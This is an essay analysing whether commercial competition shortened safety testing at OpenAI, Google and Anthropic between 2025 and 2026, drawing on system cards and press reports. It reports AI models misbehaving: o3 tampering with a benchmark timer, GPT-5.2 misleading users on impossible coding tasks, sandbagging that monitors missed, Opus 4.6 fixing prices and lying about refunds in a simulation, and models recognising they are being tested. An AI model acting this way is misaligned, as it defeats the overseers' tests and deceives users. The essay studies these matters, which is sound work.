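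Anthropic loses revenue when it enforces its usage policy or commercial terms. It estimated that customers who broke these rules brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion. OnlyCFO thinks this came mainly from companies using Claude's answers to train competing models. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do without them. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty would let the board delay a launch for more testing, but it doesn't set a minimum number of days.

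## Spring 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed the story the same morning. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). They were worried about o3, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed at programmers, without a system card. It released o3 on 16 April.

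OpenAI gave some of o3's testers less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person familiar with the GPT-4 work, who said testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months, far longer than those o3 testers had. Another source, who knew how OpenAI was testing o3, called the new pace "a recipe for disaster".

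These people are anonymous, and no public document confirms the dates they gave. The comparison may also be a little unfair, because six months seems to be the whole period in which OpenAI had GPT-4 tested, while "days" is how long particular people had with o3. OpenAI's own automated tests of o3 began during training, so they covered a longer period than any one tester had.

The sources also complained that testers often worked on earlier checkpoints, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

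The other complaint was about testing specially trained versions of models. A lab can train a model further on, say, dangerous biology and then test it to learn how far a determined attacker could push it. OpenAI had promised to do this, but the Financial Times found that it had done so only with older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini, for instance, included a result for GPT-4o, which could solve one biological task after such training, but none for any newer model. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler reviewed the public reports and found that OpenAI was the only lab to have made this promise, and that there was little evidence it was keeping it. No common standard requires such training, and OpenAI said that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke,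 its head of safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In the safety framework it revised that same week, OpenAI suggests such training only for cases such as models with downloadable weights, and Adler wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025).

### What o3's outside testers had

On the day it launched o3, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The card lists five outside organisations that had early access: METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs, and the American and British government institutes. OpenAI had therefore not reduced outside testing to a token check.

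METR's work took 15 days, according to the card. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* gives three weeks, which matches if OpenAI was counting working days. Either is longer than the one week METR had with a GPT-4.5 checkpoint before that model's release in February 2025.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent software around the model. METR wrote that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. TechCrunch first took this to mean that METR had less time than it had with an earlier model, o1, but later corrected the story to say that METR had not meant this. The correction appears in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

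Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or sabotage their work, planned up to five attempts at each of its sabotage tests. In an appendix to the system card, it says that "operational constraints" limited some tests to a single attempt, and that it got no results for certain o3 tests. It doesn't say whether the constraint was time, computing power or something else. It calls its findings a conservative lower bound on what the models can do.

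The card is also relevant to the dispute over checkpoints. OpenAI writes that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it describes METR's evaluation as one of "earlier checkpoints". In a separate image exercise, testers evaluated several successive checkpoints of o3, and OpenAI combined the results. Testers therefore had access to something close to the released model, though some of the published findings are about earlier versions.

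### Which tests a machine can do

OpenAI's main defence was that it had automated some of its tests and so needed less time. According to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, new reasoning methods let the company improve its models with less training than before, so it could release them more often, and it wanted tests that could keep up. The framework divides testing into "scalable evaluations", which are automated and have warning levels set in advance, and "deep dives", which include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. Every model the framework covers goes through the automated tests before release. Deep dives follow if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asks for them.

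The defence is convincing when it comes to running tests. OpenAI tested o3 automatically throughout training, then ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates. One part of the suite had over 100 hacking challenges, each of which the model attempted 16 times. Nobody needs to watch these more than 1,600 attempts, and a lab that has followed a model's scores for months may need only a few days at the end to confirm them.

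Models can also do much of the grading. OpenAI had an older model grade o3's long answers about biological threats, but people had to prepare the test. Specialists from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific helped write the questions and the grading criteria, and an expert checked the older model's grading. For another test, 19 scientists with doctorates answered the questions to provide a human baseline. This work is slow, but a lab can reuse it with every later model. Some of the six months spent testing GPT-4 presumably went into creating tests that already existed when o3 was tested, so a shorter testing period for o3 does not necessarily mean that its testers learned less.

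Such tests become less useful as models improve, though. By April 2025 o3 was getting near-perfect scores on OpenAI's coding interview questions, and the company wrote that its long-form biology test was reaching saturation. Every model OpenAI tried, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score on a set of virology questions. People then have to write harder tests, as OpenAI had already begun to do for hacking.

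Automated scores also go wrong when the model cheats. In one of METR's tasks, o3 had to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, sometimes by changing the timer to record an impossibly short time. METR noticed and gave those runs zero, but a script that only read the timer would have given a very high score to the runs where o3 had changed it. Testers can write a check for a trick like this only after someone has spotted it.

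Human red-teamers spent about a thousand hours on biology alone. They produced 309 unsafe conversations, which OpenAI used to test an automated monitor that blocks dangerous answers. The monitor would have missed four. Twenty-five people could do a thousand hours of red-teaming in one working week, so adding people can save some of the time. But the exercise did not let attackers try something new after the monitor had blocked them, and OpenAI said it relied on human monitoring to deal with such attempts. Adding people is unlikely to speed up this kind of attack much, because each attempt depends on the result of the last. OpenAI has since automated part of this work as well, using models to attack GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

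The specially trained versions were the hardest to automate. OpenAI eventually built some for gpt-oss, a 2025 model that anyone can download and retrain. It trained the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to see whether a malicious user could push it over the "High" threshold. OpenAI had outsiders review the experiment because few organisations other than the big labs have the equipment and skills to repeat it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had told reviewers to propose only changes it could make within 14 business days. The improvements alone could therefore take nearly three weeks, longer than some testers had to test o3.

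The order of the tests is perhaps a bigger weakness in the defence than any single step. Under the framework, if a model stays below the warning levels on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that no more work is needed. A false negative in the quick tests can then prevent the slow ones that would have caught it. The four biology tests in o3's card are all sets of questions, not laboratory studies, and the group found that o3 did not reach "High". Yet OpenAI wrote in the same card that several of its tests put its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. Slow tests are most useful when a model is that close to the threshold. Two months later, the company expected some of o3's successors to cross it and was stepping up its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

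METR saw no sign in o3's answers that the model was deliberately underperforming, but said that answers alone might not reveal it. Later in 2025, OpenAI let several outside organisations read GPT-5's written reasoning, where a plan to underperform is easier to find. In April 2026, when o3 had been on sale for a year, OpenAI added a chapter to its system card on how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's written reasoning.

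### GPT-4.1, a coding model without a card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April through its API, which developers use to build its models into their own software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* puts coding first. The model scored 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in published software, 21.4 points more than GPT-4o. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI left Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reportedly scored 70 per cent, out of the comparison. OpenAI was behind in coding and had released a model for coding customers, so if competition for coding revenue was affecting its safety work that spring, the effect should be visible in this launch.

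OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) explains that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

This is a fairly good argument about dangerous abilities. If o3 is the stronger model and falls below the "High" threshold, GPT-4.1 very probably does too. A version of o3 without refusals scored 71 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, though OpenAI used a slightly smaller set of tasks and its own software for that test. Kahn and Nolan object that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, which had itself shown some risks, and that without a report nobody could know whether GPT-4.1 exceeded the limits. The o3 results, published two days after GPT-4.1 came out, make it unlikely that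 it did.

But a system card also covers how a model behaves and how well it resists misuse, and a weaker model can be worse at both. Jurinčić, a researcher at the security firm SplxAI, told CyberScoop that he and his colleagues needed four to five hours to write instructions that kept GPT-4.1 acceptably secure. He thought less technical companies would reuse their instructions from the previous model and take on any new vulnerabilities. He also expected many businesses to switch to GPT-4.1, since OpenAI kept comparing it with GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses. A model that thousands of companies build into their products can do a lot of ordinary harm even if it isn't the most capable one available.

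The lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 doesn't show that OpenAI skipped safety tests. In May 2025, the company brought the model to ChatGPT subscribers and opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, where it promised to publish internal results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. Developers had already been using the model for about a month.

### Google's late report

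Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model, in late March 2025 without a model card (Google's name for a system card), and published a report on it only later. At release, it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists the promises this appeared to break: commitments made at the White House in July 2023, a G7 code of conduct from that October, and a pledge at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The White House commitment applied to major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, which is more or less how Google had described Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had similarly published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after release.

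Google said on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was coming. The six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the model and on the same day that OpenAI released o3 with a much longer card. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, noted that Google's card lacked key results such as those from red-teaming. He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its tests or had decided to hold back results until the model left its "preview" stage.

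The card gives some support to the second explanation. In it, Google promises a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release. But people could already use the preview, with some limits, and Google had offered the model to American college students. Google could put off its report by calling the launch a preview, even while the public used the model.

The longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to publish exact testing timelines. Google said it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, something Google had declined to confirm in April.

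All these promises were voluntary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in the Financial Times that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do. California has since passed such a law, SB 53, under which a lab that breaks its own safety commitments risks fines. Fortune (2026) reported that the first public accusation under the law came in February 2026, against OpenAI over a later coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

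### Which rivals OpenAI was watching

The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors. The Decoder and City AM name Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, while TechBriefly and Windows Central name the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models were cheap and free to download. Neither list includes Anthropic, the strongest rival in coding. One tester explained the rush by saying that "there is more demand for it", which is a commercial motive, but the demand could have come from any kind of customer. OpenAI presented o3 as a general model that could search the web and work with images as well as write code.

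Coding is also unlikely to be the main cause, because OpenAI had already faced the same complaint over GPT-4o in 2024. Staff said then that it had sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests. Anthropic's revenue had been tiny in 2023, so Anthropic's coding sales gave OpenAI little reason to rush at that point.

It is also unclear whether o3's release date moved. The sources described a short period between receiving the model and its launch, which could mean that OpenAI brought the launch forward or that it finished the model late and kept to its plan. A third possibility, suggested by OpenAI's framework, is that new models now came too often for anyone to spend six months on each. Competition could still be part of the explanation in that case, because a lab without rivals could have skipped a few releases.

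Bankston blamed a "competitive rush to dominate the field" for the missing reports, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also thought the pressure to be first had grown. The testers were closer to events than these two outside observers, and their account makes it likely that competition in general shortened the testing of o3. GPT-4.1 has a much clearer connection to coding customers, but no source has reported that OpenAI launched it early because of Anthropic, or that it would have come out later with a system card.

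## December 2025: GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's "code red"

GPT-5.2 is a better test case than o3 or GPT-4.1 because a journalist reported that OpenAI had moved its release date in response to rivals. In early December 2025, Tom Warren of The Verge, citing people familiar with OpenAI's plans, wrote that the company had moved the planned release from later in the month to 9 December because of competitive pressure, mostly from Google. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and gave a different explanation for the timing.

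OpenAI had been under growing pressure for about three weeks. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November and added it to its search engine the same day. The model soon passed OpenAI's on LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 later that month, and it led the site's coding ranking, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

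On Monday 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. A code red is less alarming than it sounds. OpenAI declares one when it wants everyone to concentrate on one thing, as Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Earlier code reds dealt with threats such as DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, according to *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). The December code red was to last eight weeks.

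Altman also told staff in the memo that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, would come out the following week, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). So the launch was already close when he declared the code red.

### Whether the date moved

Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, told reporters on launch day that the code red had helped with the release, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI had been building the model for many months, she said. Other executives added that selected business customers had been trying it for several weeks, which Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, takes to mean that OpenAI had finished it before the memo. (The customers may have had an earlier checkpoint.)

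Simo and the sources Warren cited could both be right. Suppose OpenAI had a nearly finished model in mid-November and planned to launch it shortly before Christmas, but when Gemini 3 came out, executives moved the launch up by a week or two. Altman's memo would then have included a date they had already chosen. Simo would be right that the code red didn't set the date, and Warren would be right that competition did.

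According to Kahn, Simo also said that people should not see GPT-5.2 as a direct response to Gemini 3. That must be true of the training, since nobody builds a model like this in three weeks. If she also meant the release date, she was contradicting Warren, and no public document settles which of them is right. Warren's sources are anonymous, and Simo had an obvious interest in not making the company look panicked.

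Two facts support Warren's account. He published it before the launch and missed the date by only two days. The Wall Street Journal also found that executives had overruled staff who wanted a later release, so OpenAI chose the date rather than simply launching when the model was ready. OpenAI probably moved the launch, by at most three weeks if the earlier plan was for December. Three weeks is a small change in a product calendar, but it is nearly as long as the 20 business days that the European Code of Practice suggests for testing.

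The time between releases is weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come out 97 days after GPT-5. But labs work on several models at once, and a short gap can also mean that the earlier model came out late.

### What staff wanted more time for

The account of the dispute inside OpenAI comes from the Journal's report, by Sam Schechner and colleagues. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces that report. The Journal's unnamed sources said some employees wanted a later launch so that OpenAI could first make the model "better". TechCrunch repeated this in nearly the same words, apparently without sources of its own.

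Neither version mentions safety. "Better" could include safer, and the Journal doesn't say how many employees were involved or which teams they were on, but they seem to have been worried about quality. By contrast, the people who complained about o3 in April had talked about dangerous abilities and missing tests.

Later events fit the quality reading. At a meeting with developers, Altman admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" the model's writing by prioritizing coding and reasoning, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. In his review, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the model good at following instructions but reported that people strongly disliked its personality. A few more weeks might have helped with both the writing and the personality, though Altman blamed the poor writing on OpenAI's priorities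 rather than the release date.

### What the system card shows

OpenAI published a system card, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on launch day. Nothing in the card shows that the company shortened or dropped a safety test, and it is much fuller than the previous model's card, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

| | GPT-5.1 (12 November) | GPT-5.2 (11 December) |
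|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 pages | 26 pages |
| Versions tested for hacking and AI self-improvement | "near-final checkpoints" | "final checkpoints" |
| Detailed results on dangerous abilities | None | Biology, hacking and AI self-improvement |
| Outside evaluators with reported results | None | Irregular and Apollo Research |
| Time each test took overall | Not given | Not given |

GPT-5.1 is a low standard for comparison, because OpenAI treated it as a modest update and relied on its earlier work on GPT-5. The GPT-5.2 system card includes no results from METR or the two government institutes, which were three of o3's five outside evaluators. They may have tested the model without OpenAI reporting it. Apollo seems to have had fewer constraints than it did with o3, since OpenAI describes a "full evaluation" for deception and sabotage. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable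 of causing a catastrophe by scheming, but noted that it might be more aware of being tested than some earlier models.

Irregular gave GPT-5.2 up to 1,000 turns at each of its hacking challenges. The model completed all the simulated network attacks, and its average success rate was 83 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws and 73 per cent at avoiding detection. It completed six of nine scenarios in OpenAI's own simulated networks, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching "High" for hacking.

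OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 as "High" in biology without definitive proof that it was, as it had with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and applied the same safeguards. This precaution also makes a quick launch easier. With the safeguards for "High" already in place, a worrying biology score gives the company no new reason to wait unless the model is approaching "Critical". All four biology tests were sets of questions, as they had been for o3.

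GPT-5.2's results on ordinary safety were mixed. Simo said that OpenAI was improving on "pretty much every dimension of safety". That holds for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, which matched or beat its predecessor in all eleven categories of forbidden or sensitive content. GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, scored lower than its predecessor in five of the eleven, including hate and harassment. It also became easier to trick into breaking its rules, and its score for resisting known tricks fell from 97.6 to 87.8 per cent. OpenAI attributed the drop partly to grading errors and partly to a real decline, which it promised to investigate "for future updates".

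The deception tests matter more for coding customers. In real use before launch, GPT-5.2 Thinking misled users in 1.6 per cent of cases, down from 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.1. But on coding tasks OpenAI had designed to be impossible, the rate was 25.6 per cent, up from 17.6 per cent for GPT-5.1. OpenAI calls some of these failures arguably benign, because the model tried to write a missing program from scratch instead of pretending to have succeeded.

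OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-5.2 despite such problems can't be attributed to haste from the code red, because launching with known regressions was already normal practice. A month earlier, before Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with small declines on harassment, hate and sexual content and said it was working on them.

On 24 April 2026, more than four months after customers began using GPT-5.2, OpenAI added a chapter to the model's system card on whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking, and OpenAI found what appeared to be genuine cases of deliberate underperformance that the monitor had missed. OpenAI added a similar chapter to o3's card the same month, so the delay isn't evidence that it skipped a test in December to save time.

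The card's biggest gap is its lack of dates, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular and Apollo had four days or four weeks, or whether OpenAI had planned to use the rest of December for more testing. OpenAI probably launched early, but nobody has shown that this weakened the testing.

### A consumer alarm and a business model

Altman's stated worry was ChatGPT. The chatbot's website had 5.844 billion visits in November, down from about 6 billion in October, while visits to Gemini rose by 14.3 per cent to 1.351 billion, according to Similarweb figures that Kahn and colleagues cite. The memo's first priority was to use "user signals", such as which of two answers people prefer, more effectively so that OpenAI's models would top LM Arena. Low notes that heavy use of these signals had helped make an earlier model, GPT-4o, so flattering that critics accused it of worsening some users' mental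 illness. The memo therefore created a safety risk in how OpenAI would train its next models, and that risk came from competition for consumers.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presents GPT-5.2 as a model for professional work and long-running agents, better at spreadsheets, presentations and code. The early testers that OpenAI named were all businesses, including Shopify, Zoom and the legal software company Harvey. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software development, almost five points more than GPT-5.1. The Journal reported that executives hoped the model would bring new momentum "particularly among coding and business customers". Anthropic was ahead in that market by some counts, though OpenAI disputed them.

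The mismatch makes sense if OpenAI had decided on GPT-5.2's purpose long before the code red. When Gemini 3 arrived, GPT-5.2 was the strongest model the company had nearly ready. The consumer model, with better images, more speed and a nicer personality, was due in January, and Altman planned to end the code red after that.

Coding may still have added to the hurry. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that losing the lead in raw performance to Google would "kill" the business of selling models to developers. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said two days before the launch that he thought about enterprise customers every day. But an employee who worked on ChatGPT and the coding products said that nobody feared a sudden mass defection of developers to Google. OpenAI also delayed its work on agents, which it probably would not have done if coding revenue had been its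 main concern. Altman told CNBC on launch day that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than he had feared, as The Standard reported.

OpenAI seems to have moved the release date up mainly because of Google's consumer gains, and partly to win coding revenue. It still missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and enterprise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

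OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, the version built for programmers, on 18 December, a week after the main model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) credits it with "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" and covers its safeguards separately, so OpenAI did not rely on the earlier card alone when it released its most capable coding product.

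## 5 February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other on 5 February 2026. OpenAI had rushed out GPT-5.2 in December mainly to compete with Google for consumers, but this time the competition was largely over coding. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.3-Codex for its coding agent, as part of its effort to regain the lead in that market. Three days earlier, OpenAI had released a Codex desktop app, which VentureBeat saw as a direct challenge to Claude Code. Opus 4.6 is a more general model, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic put more emphasis on its gains in other office work. But Opus 4.6 was also Anthropic's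 new flagship model, which Claude Code customers would be using.

Anthropic's lead in coding was small. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models complete tasks in a terminal, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 and OpenAI's best earlier result was 64.7. According to Nolan, GPT-5.3-Codex was markedly better at coding than earlier models from either company, so Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI was out of date almost at once.

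It is hard to say whether either company moved its release date, because neither has published an earlier plan or explained how it chose the day. The short gap between the launches is weak evidence that either did. Companies tend to announce products during the same few hours of the working day, so two that choose the same date will often launch within an hour of each other.

If one company had learned of the other's plans and moved its launch by 15 minutes to be first, that would show that it was watching its rival and wanted the headlines, but almost nothing about its testing. By the morning of a launch, a lab has finished the model and written the system card (Anthropic's ran to 212 pages), so it is too late to skip a test such as a biology trial. A company that moves a launch by minutes might also be willing to move one by weeks, but that needs separate evidence. The system cards contain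 some, because both companies describe parts of their testing in the weeks before launch.

### How Anthropic tested Opus 4.6

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic calls its safety evaluation of the model the most comprehensive it had attempted. Under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", it discloses that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the software that tested it. The model also helped analyse the results and fix problems when time was short.

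Suppose a test of dangerous abilities keeps crashing halfway through. An engineer asks Claude Code to fix it, the model rewrites part of the scoring program, and the engineer accepts the change after a glance. If the model were trying to look harmless, it could make the new program count some successes as failures. An honest mistake could have the same effect, and seems much more likely. An engineer with plenty of time would have a better chance of noticing either one.

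Anthropic didn't think the risk was significant for this model, because it believed its training was unlikely to produce dangerous hidden goals and it had found no evidence of any in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since Anthropic presumably relied in part on tests the model had helped to repair, though it also reviewed training data, examined the model's internal workings and brought in outsiders. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, still listed the practice among his main concerns about the model, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

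Anthropic doesn't say what caused the time pressure. It says development timelines "remain compressed", which sounds like a lasting condition rather than a rush to meet one date. Competition is an obvious possible cause, but nothing in the card links the time pressure to OpenAI or to coding revenue.

The company corrected the card on four dates in the month after launch, mostly in small ways. For example, it lowered one score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent after finding that the model had cheated a few more times on web search tests. None of the listed changes affected the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

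### What the outside testers could do

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. That left at most eight working days before the launch, while the European Code of Practice suggests 20. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model's output often included comments that it seemed to be in a test. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently with a customer. Apollo therefore decided that it couldn't learn much without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time, and it gave no formal assessment. In a summary they agreed on, Apollo and Anthropic say that the work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

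Apollo's difficulty came from the model's awareness of being tested, and more days with the same tests would not have solved it. But a short test period makes this kind of problem worse. Apollo needed new tests, and Charnock and colleagues had warned that evaluators with one to three weeks usually can't design one. Anthropic could have delayed the launch until Apollo had built them but chose not to, so an outside verdict on alignment was evidently not a condition for release.

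The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test whether an early version of the model would sabotage AI safety research if a lab used it internally, and found no instances. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of these interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for the two older Claude models. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it picked correctly 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's own work also suggested that the model had become better at recognising evaluations and less likely to mention them. The company tried to get round this by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test and rerunning some of its evaluations.

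The institute's staff warned that they had tested only a limited number of scenarios and that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when it was confident of not being caught. They later confirmed that their findings seemed to hold for the final version. Three days of testing were also enough to show that Opus 4.6 refused 26 per cent of requests to help with safety research, compared with around 60 per cent for its predecessors.

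Andon Labs had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business, mainly to test its abilities. The model fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds, though its instructions did tell it to do whatever it took to maximise profits. Anthropic responded by advising developers to be more careful than before with such instructions.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the outside testers had too little time. He also expected that, after proper testing, he would probably have been fine with releasing Opus 4.6 under the existing precautions. That seems fair, because nobody found a reason to stop the launch, but the outside testers had little chance of finding a subtle one.

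### Tests that had become too easy

Anthropic's framework at the time sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and the company released Opus 4.6 under Level 3. It had to decide whether the model crossed either of two thresholds that required more safeguards. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The other concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

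Anthropic used to rely on automated tasks to rule out that a model had reached the research threshold. A model that scored below a set mark was clearly not capable enough. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those marks, so the tasks could no longer show that it couldn't replace a researcher. Reaching them didn't prove that it could, because the tasks were much shorter than a researcher's projects.

In their place, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model on long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that Opus 4.6, with the supporting software they had or would soon have, could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful software. One automated test gave this view some support, since the model did more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with Anthropic's standard one.

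Sixteen people is a small sample, and all of them worked for the company that wanted to launch. But few outsiders know the job well enough to answer, and expert judgement is also a normal part of testing in biology. A survey is quicker than building tasks that take a model days to complete, though Anthropic said it might build such tasks later. Models would have become too capable for the old tests even if Anthropic had no competitors, but a lab in less of a hurry could have built the harder tests first.

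A wrong answer on this threshold would have had limited consequences. Crossing it would have committed Anthropic to level 3 security, which it already had, and to a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised to write a report to that standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on a subjective judgement. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after releasing the model to customers, and METR (2026) reviewed the report after that. For this threshold, the hurry seems to have meant that customers used the model for a few days before anyone outside Anthropic could read the safety case.

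For the more serious weapons threshold, Anthropic kept its slow tests with human participants. In a trial with experts, participants got slightly less help from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, and their plans still contained errors that would have made the plans fail. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold but that the result was "less clear" than it would like. One reason was that the company had a limited understanding of what an attacker would need, partly because some of that information is restricted.

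Anthropic's framework had no formal threshold for hacking, the area most closely connected with coding ability, so no hacking score could have stopped the launch under the framework. The model solved almost every challenge on Cybench, a standard set of hacking problems, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress. It planned harder tests and better monitoring for misuse, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did its own assessment.

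### OpenAI's first "High" rating for hacking

OpenAI's framework had a "High" threshold for cybersecurity, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as crossing it. A model crosses the threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important flaws. Fortune (2026) noted on launch day that OpenAI had ruled out releasing such a model without safeguards.

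OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests for a "High" cybersecurity rating: professional hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.2-Codex, for instance, wasn't consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three and completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, up from 8. The simulated networks lacked the active defences of real ones, so OpenAI still had no definitive evidence that the model was "High" and applied the rating as a precaution.

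The rating was no surprise, because OpenAI had said in December that it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI says the safeguards took months of intensive work. As with the biology safeguards for GPT-5.2, preparing early made a quick launch easier, and OpenAI seems to have planned well here.

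OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful tasks, such as stealing passwords. A fast classifier picks out conversations about security and passes them to a second model, which judges how dangerous they are. OpenAI can then send risky requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety*. It can also warn, restrict or ban the account. People who often do advanced security work have to verify their identity to keep full access.

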